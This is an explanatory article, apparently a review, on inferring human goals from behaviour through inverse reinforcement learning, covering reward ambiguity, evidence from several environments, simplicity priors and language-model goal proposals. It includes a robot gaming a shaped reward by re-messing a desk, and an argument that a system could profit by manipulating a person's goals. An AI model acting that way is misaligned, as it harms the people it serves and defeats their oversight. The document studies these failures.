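If the robot stopped once the desk was tidy, a messy desk would be worth about 14.5 points to it. Messing up a tidy desk loses 10 points but leads to a messy desk with a discounted value of 0.9 × 14.5, or about 13 points. The robot would therefore keep messing up the desk to tidy it again. Under the original goal, it would keep trying until the desk was tidy and then leave it alone. If the shaped reward could depend on the next state, a failed attempt would earn −1, as it does under the original goal, and the shaping would be harmless again.

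### When combining kinds of feedback helps

Lazzati and Metelli treat each piece of feedback as the set of rewards that fit it. A learner with several pieces keeps only the rewards that fit all of them. More feedback therefore never adds candidates, but it narrows them down only if it rules out a reward that fit all the earlier feedback.

A single comparison can distinguish goals that unlimited behaviour in one environment can't. If the learner shows the woman one run in which the paper reaches the tray and another in which it falls on the floor, her preference for the first counts against the hypothesis that she values dropped papers. A ranking can also be combined with behaviour. Suppose the learner knows how she ranks three outcomes, but not whether she would prefer the middle one to an even gamble between the other two. Seeing her choose the middle one over the gamble wouldn't by itself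 show which of the other two is better, but with the ranking it places the middle outcome in the upper half of the scale.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of evidence always reduces ambiguity if each settles something that the other leaves open. If one settles everything the other does, the other adds nothing once evidence is unlimited. For example, a learner with unlimited noisy comparisons of complete runs gains nothing from watching the same person's noisy behaviour, though watching might still speed up learning when data is limited. Most kinds of evidence from a single environment leave similar questions open, and Skalse and colleagues suggest that watching a person in several environments could settle more of them.

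## What evidence from several environments adds

A learner who watches a person in several environments gets varied evidence, as a child does from hearing a word in several situations. For example, the woman at the desk may want every paper in the tray, or she may just want no papers on the desk. Watching her in an office with a shredder could show which. Researchers have worked out how many environments a learner needs, how different they must be, and which goals no collection of environments can reveal.

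### Choosing the environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) gave the learner as much freedom as possible. The learner decides what each action does, then sees what the person would do in every state. In their model, the person never makes mistakes, and her reward depends only on the state she is in.

Amin and Singh separate two reasons why a learner may fail to identify a reward. Some rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment because they differ only in scale, like prices in dollars and cents, or by a constant. Other rewards lead to the same behaviour only in the environments the learner has tried, and more experiments can distinguish them. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, so Amin and Singh require the learner to succeed only when the person cares about something.

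The method first finds the person's best and worst states. The learner pairs up the states and lets her stay where she is or switch to the partner state. If she stays, she likes her current state at least as much as the partner. One experiment tests all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 1,000 states, ten experiments find the best one and ten more find the worst.

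The learner then measures the other states against the best and worst states. In each state, the person can stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. If the best state is worth 1, the worst 0 and another state 0.3, the person in that other state takes the gamble when the chance of the best state is 50%, refuses at 25% and accepts at 37.5%. After these three experiments, the learner knows that the state is worth between 0.25 and 0.375. Seven experiments narrow the range for every state to less than 0.01, bringing the total to 27. A million states would need about 47. The number of experiments grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the learner will accept.

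Although these experiments are few, each one reveals a choice in every state, so with 1,000 states, 27 experiments show about 27,000 choices. A learner cannot realistically make any action lead anywhere, so Amin and Singh also studied a learner who must pick from a fixed set of environments. At each step, the learner picks the environment that would rule out the most candidate rewards if the person's behaviour there were as uninformative as possible. This strategy needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible one.

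They tested the method on simulated mazes of 100 squares, which the learner could alter only by placing walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. In the best single maze, the largest error in the estimated rewards was more than 5 points. After 25 mazes, it was 0.97 points if the learner picked the mazes at random and 0.27 if it used the method. Most of the improvement therefore came from variety alone, but with the method the learner needed only 16 mazes, rather than 25, to get the error down to 0.97.

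### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues consider a person who makes mistakes at a known rate. Her choices in one environment mix the immediate reward of each action with the value of the state it leads to. If β is 1, any reward that fits her behaviour has the form

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state),

where π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in that state. The learner can observe π but not V, and every choice of V gives a reward that fits.

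If she has the same reward in a second environment, the formula must give the same r there. Setting the two expressions equal removes r and leaves a set of linear equations in the two sets of values. With S states and A actions, there are S × A equations and 2S unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the equations determine the values up to a constant, the reward is also fixed up to a constant. The learner can't find that constant, because adding the same number to every reward never changes what she does.

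Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. The coefficients of the unknown values form a table with one row per equation. The rank of the table is the largest number of rows we can pick without any being a combination of the others. Two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2S − 1. For three environments, a similar table must have rank 3S − 1.

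### The desk with two discount rates

In the desk example, the woman can "stay" or "switch", where switching tidies a messy desk or messes up a tidy one. Suppose the learner watches her act under discount rates of 0.9 and 0.4. A discount rate can stand for the chance that a situation continues, so she might have the lower rate at a desk she expects to lose soon. These rates give the following coefficients.

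| Equation | Messy, rate 0.9 | Tidy, rate 0.9 | Messy, rate 0.4 | Tidy, rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, messy desk | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stay, tidy desk | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Switch, messy desk | 1 | −0.9 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Switch, tidy desk | −0.9 | 1 | −0.4 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same sum as the last two, so the rank is at most 3. The first three rows are linearly independent, so the rank is exactly 3. With two states, 2S − 1 is also 3, so the condition holds. If both discount rates were 0.9, the last two columns would repeat the first two and the rank would be 2.

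We can also recover her reward from her behaviour under the original goal. Cao and colleagues increase the value of later steps by a small bonus for unpredictable choices, so the percentages differ slightly from those in the earlier example.

| Behaviour | Rate 0.9 | Rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies a messy desk | 60.4% | 37.5% |
| Keeps a tidy desk tidy | 91.9% | 81.6% |

Let x be how much more a tidy desk is worth to her than a messy one at the higher rate, and y the same difference at the lower rate. The log-odds of tidying a messy desk are 0.42 at the higher rate and −0.51 at the lower. The immediate rewards are the same in both cases, so the change must come from the future:

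0.9x − 0.4y = 0.93.

Comparing "keep a tidy desk tidy" with "leave a messy desk" in the same way gives

0.6y − 0.1x = 0.575.

The solution is x ≈ 1.58 and y ≈ 1.22, so tidying must earn 0.42 − 0.9 × 1.58 = −1 point compared with leaving the desk messy. The same method gives 1 point for keeping it tidy and 0 for messing it up, as in the original goal.

The shaped goal, which gives 8 points for tidying and −10 for messing up, produces the same behaviour at the higher rate. But at the lower rate, someone with that goal would tidy a messy desk about 99% of the time instead of 37.5%.

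The fourth equation provides a check. The log-odds of keeping a tidy desk tidy must also change by 0.93 between the two rates. If they don't, no reward fits both sets of behaviour, so the learner has made a wrong assumption about her.

A second office with the same discount rate would also work if tidying failed half the time there, and the rank would again be 3. In that office, a robot with the shaped goal would keep messing up the desk to tidy it again, so watching the woman there before deploying the robot would have exposed the mistake.

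### Environments that are too similar

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows the person's choice probabilities exactly. Real estimates contain errors, which matter more when the environments are nearly alike. In the desk example, solving the equations involves dividing by the difference between the discount rates. With rates of 0.9 and 0.4, an error of 0.01 in the learner's estimate of 0.575 changes the estimated reward for tidying by about 0.007 points. With rates of 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in the corresponding estimate would change it by 0.8 points.

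Errors in the learner's knowledge of the environment can also make the rank look higher than it is. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for estimated environments, in which the table must pass by a margin that grows with the possible error.

Sufficient variety may be common in simple simulations. Rolland and colleagues generated pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and all 100 trials met the condition. They also recovered the reward up to a constant on a grid of 100 squares, either by changing how often the agent slipped or by changing only the discount rate.

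A deadline can provide variety within a single environment. Suppose the woman leaves the office in two steps and won't care about the desk after that. On the last step, her choices depend only on immediate rewards, and she tidies a messy desk about 27% of the time. One step earlier, a tidy desk still has some future value, and with a discount rate of 0.9 she tidies about 47.5% of the time. The change shows how much more she values being at a tidy desk than a messy one on the last step, which the learner was missing. Cao and colleagues prove that two steps are enough in a case like this if the final reward is known. Larger environments need longer horizons, and some never provide enough variety.

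### Things the person cannot influence

Suppose each step is sunny or rainy regardless of what the woman does. One possible goal ignores the weather, and another adds 3 points for each sunny step. If half of all steps are sunny, the second goal adds an average of 1.5 points per step, or 15 points in total at a discount rate of 0.9. She collects those points whether or not she tidies, so both goals lead to the same choices. A sunnier city would raise the total by the same amount for every plan.

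Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one that depends only on its own past, as the weather does, then no number of environments identifies the reward, even up to a constant. This is true even if the variable affects everything else. For example, the woman may close the window when it rains, which suggests that she dislikes wet papers but doesn't show how much she would like the rain to stop.

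A learner that is wrong about how she values sunshine can still choose well if neither of them can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for this kind of transfer. Every reward that fits the observed behaviour leads to the best policy in a new environment if and only if watching her there would reveal nothing more about her reward.

They illustrated this on a grid where wind pushes the agent one square at a time. The reward was never identifiable, however many experts they observed. But observing four experts under different wind patterns was enough to find the best policy under a new pattern, and observing more did not help.

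The missing information matters when the learner can do something that the person couldn't. Suppose the landlord has always set the temperature in the woman's office. Her behaviour there may be as consistent with preferring 10 degrees as with preferring 20. If a robot later controls the heating, it has to act on a preference that her behaviour never revealed. Watching her for longer under the old conditions would not have helped. The simplest remedy is to ask her, or watch what she does once she can use the thermostat herself.

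AI systems may often be in this position, because people want them to do things that people can't do themselves. The more variables a system can influence, the more of its goals will concern variables that were exogenous in the evidence.

### Rewards built from known features

A learner can remove much of the ambiguity by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a standard economic model in which a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. The model has 20 levels of capital, 20 levels of productivity and 20 possible rates of investment, so an unrestricted reward consists of 8,000 separate numbers.

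Observing two firms that faced different amounts of random variation gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed. The researchers then assumed that the reward depends only on sales, existing capital and investment, which leaves three unknown weights. Using a version of the rank condition for known features, they showed that observing the two firms is enough to identify these weights exactly. The constant is also determined, because no weighting of these features gives the same reward in every situation.

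Productivity is still outside the firm's control, but in this model it affects the reward only through sales, which the firm can change by investing. The restriction therefore links productivity to sales, but the evidence doesn't support that link. If the owner also enjoyed good years for their own sake, the firm would invest in the same way and the learner would miss this part of the goal.

### Getting more from each demonstration

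Changing an environment is often easier than collecting demonstrations in it. A robotics lab can easily change an object's weight, for example, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing the environment in which to request the next demonstration. The learner first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests demonstrations in whichever environment would add the most information.

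An environment provides information about a feature's weight if changing that weight would change the person's behaviour there. If it wouldn't, no number of demonstrations in that environment will help estimate the weight. After the first phase, the largest loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, although the guaranteed length of the first phase does.

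In experiments, the method learned equally transferable rewards from as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives. The guarantee assumes that the learner has the relevant features and the correct rate at which the person makes mistakes. If that rate is wrong, some loss may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a teacher first pick environments that rule out different rewards, then pick informative, low-effort feedback within them. On new environments, rewards learned this way led to much smaller losses than rewards learned from the same amount of feedback spread evenly.

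With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the candidates most, because each one compares the chosen action with many alternatives at once. Comparisons narrowed them most when feedback was unlimited, because any two runs can be compared.

Sometimes a learner has demonstrations from only one environment and must act in another. The usual approach is to estimate the reward first and then plan with it, so any error in the estimate carries over to the plan. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve both problems together, which cancels the part of the error that would grow in direct proportion to mistakes in the first step. They prove limits on the remaining loss, and tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory.

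Their method makes better use of the data but doesn't remove the underlying ambiguity. It fixes the average reward in each state in advance, which selects one of the rewards that fit the data. One common convention sets the reward for a particular action to zero in every state. If we did this for "stay" in the desk example, we would get the shaped goal, and the method would transfer that wrong goal very accurately. To avoid this, a learner needs a good reason for the convention or evidence from another environment.

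*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from many people with different goals in one environment. For example, a city may want to predict how commuters will travel after a train line closes, although each has used only a few routes. The method assumes that everyone's choices are mixtures of a few shared patterns. If these patterns reflect concerns about speed and cost, other people's journeys can show how a commuter would probably behave at a station she has never used.

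This works only if the people who pass through each station differ enough to reveal all the patterns. If everyone there weighs speed and cost in the same proportions, the learner can't separate the two. With 128 people, the method ran up to 13 times faster than one that learned each goal separately. It too fixes the average reward in each state by assumption. Pooling evidence across people therefore fills in situations that an individual never visited, but it doesn't replace evidence from a second environment.

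If no further evidence is available, the learner must still choose among rewards that lead to different behaviour in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, suggest planning with the average of the rewards that fit the evidence. If an outcome could equally well be worth 2 or 8 points, the learner treats it as worth 5. This minimises the average loss across the candidate rewards, but the true loss may be much larger, and the average reward depends on how the learner weights the candidates. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others before the learner has seen any behaviour, so Lazzati and Metelli derive weights that avoid this bias.

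### Features that are always present

A large number of episodes can still lack variety. Suppose the woman has filed 10,000 papers in an office where the tray is the only place to put them. The learner may know very precisely how often she files papers and still have no evidence about whether she wants them in the tray or just off the desk.

In the word-learning model, Blythe and colleagues expect learning to slow in proportion to the correlation time, which is how long the same meanings keep recurring. In goal inference, the equivalent might be how long a person stays in one environment.

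Suppose one office in ten has a shredder, and seeing the woman work in such an office would settle which goal she has. The learner must watch her in 44 offices to have a 99% chance of seeing her in one with a shredder, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. If she works in a different office every day, this takes 44 days. If she stays in each office for 200 days, it takes 8,800 days, or about 24 years. If she never moves, the correlation time is infinite, and the learner never finds out unless her only office has a shredder.

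Moving her between offices helps only if something relevant changes. If none of the offices has a shredder, the correlation lasts as long as it would have in a single room. A correlation with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, lasts through every environment where she can't influence that variable.

A word learner may sometimes fail to think of a meaning that is always present, and can then eliminate it. A system that checks every candidate reward against every episode cannot eliminate a goal this way. If two goals predict the same behaviour in every environment the system has seen, it can distinguish them only by using another kind of evidence or by preferring one in advance.

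## What could rank goals by plausibility

When behaviour fits two goals equally well, a learner needs some other reason to rank the intended one first. Word learners have one, because speakers and learners tend to make the same guesses about what a word means. To rank goals, researchers have considered simplicity, shared human assumptions and the guesses of language models.

### Why learners' guesses suit words

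Suppose some natural process produces the numbers 1, 2, 3. The next number might be 4, but the process might also turn back to 2, stay at 3 or jump to 5. *Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution* (Chater and Christiansen, 2010) contrasts this problem with the much easier one of continuing the sequence as other people would. Most people would go on with 4, 5, 6. Similarly, when the economist Thomas Schelling asked people to pick a time and place to meet someone in New York, many chose noon at Grand Central Station. That hunch wouldn't help them guess where a randomly chosen event in New York took place.

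A child learning a word is in the same position as the people trying to meet. The child only has to guess what earlier learners guessed, and those learners had similar minds.

Languages also change to suit their learners. In *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, Griffiths and Kalish showed that in a chain of Bayesian learners, each learning from the one before, the probability of each language eventually matches the learners' prior. Suppose a word could mean "rabbit" or "white", and every learner gives "rabbit" a prior probability of 80%. Each learner hears one use, which suggests the speaker's meaning 90% of the time, and then picks a meaning at random according to the updated probabilities. If the first speaker means "white", the next learner has a 37% chance of taking the word to mean "rabbit". That chance rises to 77% after five generations and almost 80% after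 ten.

*The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes an experiment in which Simon Kirby and colleagues studied such chains with people. The first participant learned 27 random strings of letters for 27 pictures, which showed three shapes in three colours moving in three ways. Each later participant learned the strings that the previous one had typed from memory. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* reviews models and experiments of this kind, in which languages become easier to learn as learners pass them on. Blythe and colleagues expect word meanings to become easier to learn in the same way, because a meaning that no learner could infer would be bound to change, but they say explicit models of this process for words would still be worth building.

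### Whether goals adapt to observers

People also pick up some goals from one another. A newcomer to an office may file papers in the tray because everybody else does, and a colleague who knows the custom will guess why. Chater and Christiansen tentatively suggest that moral codes and the understanding of other minds, like language, are things people have to coordinate on. A human observer can also ask what they would want in the other person's place, which works if the two are alike.

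A new word soon means "rabbit" if everyone takes it to mean that, but a person's goals don't generally change to fit what observers believe. The woman tidying her desk may still be looking for her letter even if everyone who sees her thinks she is expecting a visitor.

A system could create the fit by changing what she wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why it might gain by doing so. Suppose a system is 99% sure that she wants a tidy desk, which would be worth 10 points to her. It gives the other 1% to the hypothesis that what she really wants is whatever she wants after being manipulated. If the system could make her crave something easy to supply, worth 2,000 points under that hypothesis, it would expect 20 points from manipulating her and about 10 from tidying. Changing a person's goals defeats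 the purpose of learning them, whereas learners can change a word's meaning without harm because another meaning would have served as well.

### The losing chess player

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this rule could identify a person's goal when the learner doesn't know how rational the person is.

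They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The planner therefore contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The learner already knows the person's policy. A pair fits if its planner, applied to its reward function, produces that policy.

A man who keeps losing at chess probably wants to win and plays badly, but other combinations of goal and skill fit his moves equally well.

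| Pair | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 1 for winning, −1 for losing | Looks a move or two ahead and overlooks threats |
| Reversed | −1 for winning, 1 for losing | Does what the reasonable planner would do for the opposite reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Makes his actual moves, whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 for each move he actually makes, 0 for any other | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward |
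| Anti-greedy | −1 for each move he actually makes, 0 for any other | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. They also use the indifferent planner to prove their first theorem, that any reward function can fit any behaviour when paired with some planner. The indifferent planner makes the same moves whatever the reward, so we can pair it with any reward function, including one for moving knights to the edge of the board.

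The reversed pair fits because its two reversals cancel out. If p is the reasonable planner and R the reward for winning, the reversed planner −p does what p would do with the opposite reward, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to the reversed reward gives (−p)(−R) = p(R), which is how he plays. By the same argument, a grandmaster might be someone who wants to lose but consistently picks winning moves.

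Watching him in more situations doesn't help. If he plays better when someone offers him £100 for a win, the reversed pair describes a man who wants to lose and to avoid money, and who fails at both. The methods that used several environments to identify a reward all relied on knowing the planner.

A system that knows nothing about a person's planner has no safe way to help them. Suppose it must choose between two options, each worth between −1 and 1 to the person. The wrong choice can lose them 2 points, tossing a coin can lose them 1 point on average, and no strategy guarantees a smaller loss. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a similar general result in 2017, that whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

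### How simple the wrong answers are

Similar results hold for many learning problems, and researchers usually get around them by assuming that simpler hypotheses are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a pair's probability.

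The proof starts from the simplest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward function gives the man's policy. A short instruction turns this policy into the indifferent pair, which has a reward of zero and a planner that always outputs the policy. Other short instructions turn the policy into the greedy or anti-greedy pair. If these instructions take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is also within c bits of the reasonable one.

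Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language with short instructions. They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer than the simplest one, and argue for this informally.

The prior's ranking of the pairs depends heavily on the conjecture. Suppose the simplest pair takes 50,000 bits and c is 100. If the reasonable pair takes 51,000 bits, the prior makes the indifferent pair at least 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable. But if the reasonable pair is itself the simplest, the prior may make it up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as probable as the indifferent pair, even though the theorem counts all these pairs as similarly complex. The reversed pair may be closer in probability to the reasonable one. If reversing takes ten bits, the prior makes the man who wants to win about 1,000 times as probable as the man who wants to lose, and in another language the man who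 wants to lose might be more probable.

The main argument for the conjecture is that a reasonable pair contains information that the behaviour does not, namely which of the man's moves are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price reflects the bias, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

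People also disagree about what is rational. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular reasonable pair would therefore contain information about whoever judged the behaviour. Finally, nobody has found a simple rule for separating preferences from mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann regard as suggestive but not proof.

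These arguments are fairly convincing for a whole human life but weaker for simple agents, because "wants to win and looks two moves ahead" may well be the shortest description of how a basic chess program plays.

In the published reviews of the conference version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer objected that a draft assumed the extra complexity without justifying it and set no upper limit on the constant c. The authors' reply about complexity convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score. The final version still sets no limit on c and calls a language reasonable if c seems "intuitively low enough".

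The result would be false without some restriction on the language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes a very long program to describe. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest, but only because the designer already knew which pair was reasonable.

Other measures of simplicity have the same weakness. Counting a program's running time seems to penalise the greedy pair, because its planner has to work out the man's actual move once for every legal move it compares. A small change to the planner avoids this repetition. Requiring a simple reward function still allows the indifferent pair, and requiring a simple planner still allows the greedy pair. If the planner and the reward function must be equally complex, a learner can combine the two pairs, for example by treating the man as indifferent when he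 plays White and as greedy when he plays Black.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Despite all this, almost anyone watching the man would say that he wants to win. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a forum post with an early version of the argument, ends with the question of how people manage this. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that human observers must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and are not learned from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as acting more or less rationally.

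This answer is consistent with the theorem, which rules out identifying a goal from behaviour and simplicity alone. It shows that people have a ranking, but not that the ranking is correct. Observers who agree about the man's goal can all be wrong, whereas a word means what everyone agrees it means. Where people disagree, as they do over the Allais paradox, a system has no single human ranking to copy.

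An assumption can be short even when the goal it identifies is complicated. Some programs store a reward function and a planner separately, and choose actions by applying the planner to the reward function. A short rule could locate the reward function in such a program, however long the function is. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker player, Alice, to show why it helps to examine how an agent decides. Alice has a strong hand and calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him and be inferring from his confidence that he has the better cards. She takes the same action in both cases, but we could tell them apart by the steps of her decision if we knew what her internal symbols meant.

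Even a program's code may not be enough to identify its goal. A commenter on the forum post proposes chess programs with unusual preferences, such as keeping both bishops. The post's author replies that if a program protects its bishops, its goal might be to keep them, or its goal might be to win and a programming error might make it overvalue bishops. Someone reading the code could see the high value but couldn't tell whether it was a mistake.

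The participant who proposed the chess programs also suggests assuming only that people learn from experience. Suppose a toddler choosing between a cupcake and a cricket first tries the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If people's choices tend to get better by their own standards, the toddler prefers the cupcake. This assumption also counts against the reversed chess player, who would have to get steadily worse at losing as he gained experience. It helps less with mistakes that people never learn to correct.

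One could also rank planners by how well they would achieve a wide range of randomly chosen goals. The reversed planner would do badly, because it pursues the opposite of every goal, and the indifferent planner would do no better than chance. But a perfectly rational planner would rank highest, and it fits the man's play if his goal is to make exactly the moves he makes. To rule out that goal, the learner would also have to assume that complicated goals should be penalised more heavily than complicated planners. Building the reward from a few known features would rule it out too, but somebody has to choose the features.

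### Learning the assumptions from people

A system might learn these assumptions from human judgements instead. Suppose a person says that losing the queen was a mistake, and the system treats this as true. It can then reject the indifferent and greedy pairs, under which the man never makes mistakes, and the reversed pair, under which losing the queen helped him. If it also treats as true a person's judgement that taking a rook was a good move, it can reject the anti-greedy pair, under which he always makes the worst move available. Together, these two judgements exclude all the wrong pairs in the table.

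A learner can change any of these pairs to agree with the judgements in the judged positions and leave the pair unchanged in every other position. Whether the judgements help in those other positions depends on how well the system generalises from them.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples give the system a rough idea of what a preference is. It can then learn much more from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, because it understands them roughly as their authors intended. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring, for instance, resembles a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias, so a system that learned from examples of one bias could immediately make large errors on another.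 Armstrong argues that more intelligence would not solve this, because the categories are not well defined.

Without trusted judgements, the theorem would still apply even if a system had everything people have ever written. Writing is also behaviour, so a system could predict every sentence of a psychology paper without taking any of it as true, much as we can predict what a dishonest politician will say without believing it.

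A commenter on the post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The chess player might launch a reckless attack and later regret it. If his preferences stayed the same and only his biases changed, the difference between his move and his later opinion would reveal a bias. This could reduce the number of labels a system needs. But his opinion is also behaviour, and a planner that reversed both his moves and his opinions would still fit. The comparison helps only if the system assumes that his preferences stayed the same.

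### Proposing a few goals and checking them

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* that people watching someone act think of a few likely goals, rather than comparing every possible one, and then discard those that would make the person's actions irrational. They tested this with a game in which somebody stacks lettered blocks to spell an unknown word. Each of 100 participants watched eight of 16 scenarios and could add or remove guesses as the tower grew. The blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words, depending on the scenario.

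Their algorithm proposes words by completing the letters already stacked, using statistics about which letters tend to follow others. It then calculates how efficiently the observed actions would lead to each word. Every step that an action adds to the shortest route makes that action about 2.7 times less likely. For example, after someone puts "i" on "nk", the algorithm may propose "pink". If the person then puts "t" on "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because they would have to move the "t" again to reach the "p".

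The algorithm also corrects for how often it proposes each word by dividing the word's weight by the probability of proposing it. It therefore ranks words both by how likely they are to be the goal (the prior) and by how likely they are to be considered (the proposal probability). The second ranking is much like plausibility in the word-learning model.

The table compares three methods, using the faster of two settings for the calculation of routes.

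| Method | Average probability given to the right word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every word | 15.3% | 7.31 |
| Proposing and checking, 2 words kept | 17.7% | 0.08 |
| Proposing and checking, 50 words kept | 17.8% | 0.95 |
| Proposing without checking, 50 words | 14.6% | 0.003 |

Proposing and checking was therefore slightly more accurate than checking every word, and much faster. The small advantage may not hold for other words, since the test used only 16, which the researchers chose to illustrate particular patterns. The algorithm was also unreliable when it kept two words. The probability it assigned to the right word had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points between runs, compared with five when it kept 50 words.

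Proposing and checking also came closest to what people guessed. On a scale where 1 means identical guesses, its overlap with the participants' guesses was 0.33 to 0.36. Checking every word scored 0.31, and proposing without checking scored 0.30 to 0.32. The overlap between two groups of participants was 0.44. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 175 of the 800 responses because the participants never updated their guesses or never removed any, so the comparison leaves out some of the people who revised their guesses least.

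The best-fitting prior was much flatter than word frequencies in ordinary English. Taking the fourth root of the frequencies, the usual way to flatten them, makes a word that is 10,000 times rarer than another only ten times less likely. People apparently expect the goal of a word game to be less ordinary than the words in everyday speech.

Unusual words were still hard to infer. In one scenario the word was "chump", but the stacking made "jump" and "hump" seem likely. Most participants did not think of "chump" until the twelfth and last step, and the algorithm with two words usually missed it too. The method that checked every word gave it a substantial probability by the tenth step.

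A rare goal takes much longer to infer when the learner has to think of it first. If the prior gives the target one chance in a million, a Bayesian learner who checks every goal needs about 14 extra nats of evidence to overcome it, or roughly 280 episodes at 0.05 nats each. A learner who instead samples goals from the prior needs a million proposals on average before the target comes up. Halving the target's probability doubles this second learner's wait but barely delays the first. The wait is shorter if the evidence guides the proposals, since "chump" is easy to think of once most of its letters are in place, but what people do in daily life doesn't usually reveal their goals so directly.

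### Language models as sources of likely goals

Few domains have a dictionary of goals, but a language model can propose goals in ordinary words, and it has learned from a lot of writing in which people explain what they and others want. It would probably answer, as most people would, that the losing chess player wants to win. It may therefore supply some of the shared assumptions that behaviour can't. It would also pass on people's shared mistakes and their tendency to overlook rare goals.

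*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model suggests goals during a conversation. The system compares these goals by estimating how likely a language model is to produce the user's words when role-playing a person with each goal. Suppose the candidates are "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and the user asks for something sweet. The model is more likely to produce this request when role-playing someone who wants cocoa, so that goal becomes more probable.

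The system also includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model plays a person with no stated goal. If the user asks for something refreshing, neither cocoa nor noodles explains the request well, so the unspecified goal becomes the most likely. The system then asks the model for new candidates. If the unspecified goal is still the most likely, the system takes no action. This addresses a weakness of ordinary Bayesian learning, which can become certain of the best hypothesis on its list even when all of them are poor.

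Ma and colleagues tested the system on ten shopping tasks and five tasks for a simulated household robot. Human raters scored its results significantly higher than those of a version that asked a language model for the likeliest goal without calculating probabilities. They did not score it significantly higher than a version that kept no list of goals and acted on the whole conversation. When a language model did the rating, the full system also beat this simpler version on the shopping tasks, but not on the robot tasks.

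The users in these tests were language models told to want something, such as a gluten-free chocolate cake. Shared habits may help one model guess what another means, as they help a child learn words, so the results could overstate how well the system would understand people. The experiments also used GPT-4o mini and a small version of Llama 3, which newer models have far surpassed.

The researchers set the language model to choose the most likely words every time, so it gives essentially the same suggestions whenever it sees the same conversation. If it has missed a goal, asking again doesn't help, and the user has to say something that brings the goal up. A model that picked its words at random from its own probabilities could, in principle, eventually propose any goal that words can express. The system also deletes goals that remain the least likely for several rounds or that the language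 model labels irrelevant, so it could delete an unusual goal that the user has barely mentioned.

None of the shopping or robot tasks involved a very unusual goal. In a separate test of the probability calculation, the system had to match the correct answer to a multiple-choice question with a rephrased version of it. Adding the unspecified goal lowered accuracy only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.2%. But the right answer was always on the list, so the test did not measure how often the system would notice that a person's real goal was missing.

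## When the learner's picture of the person is wrong

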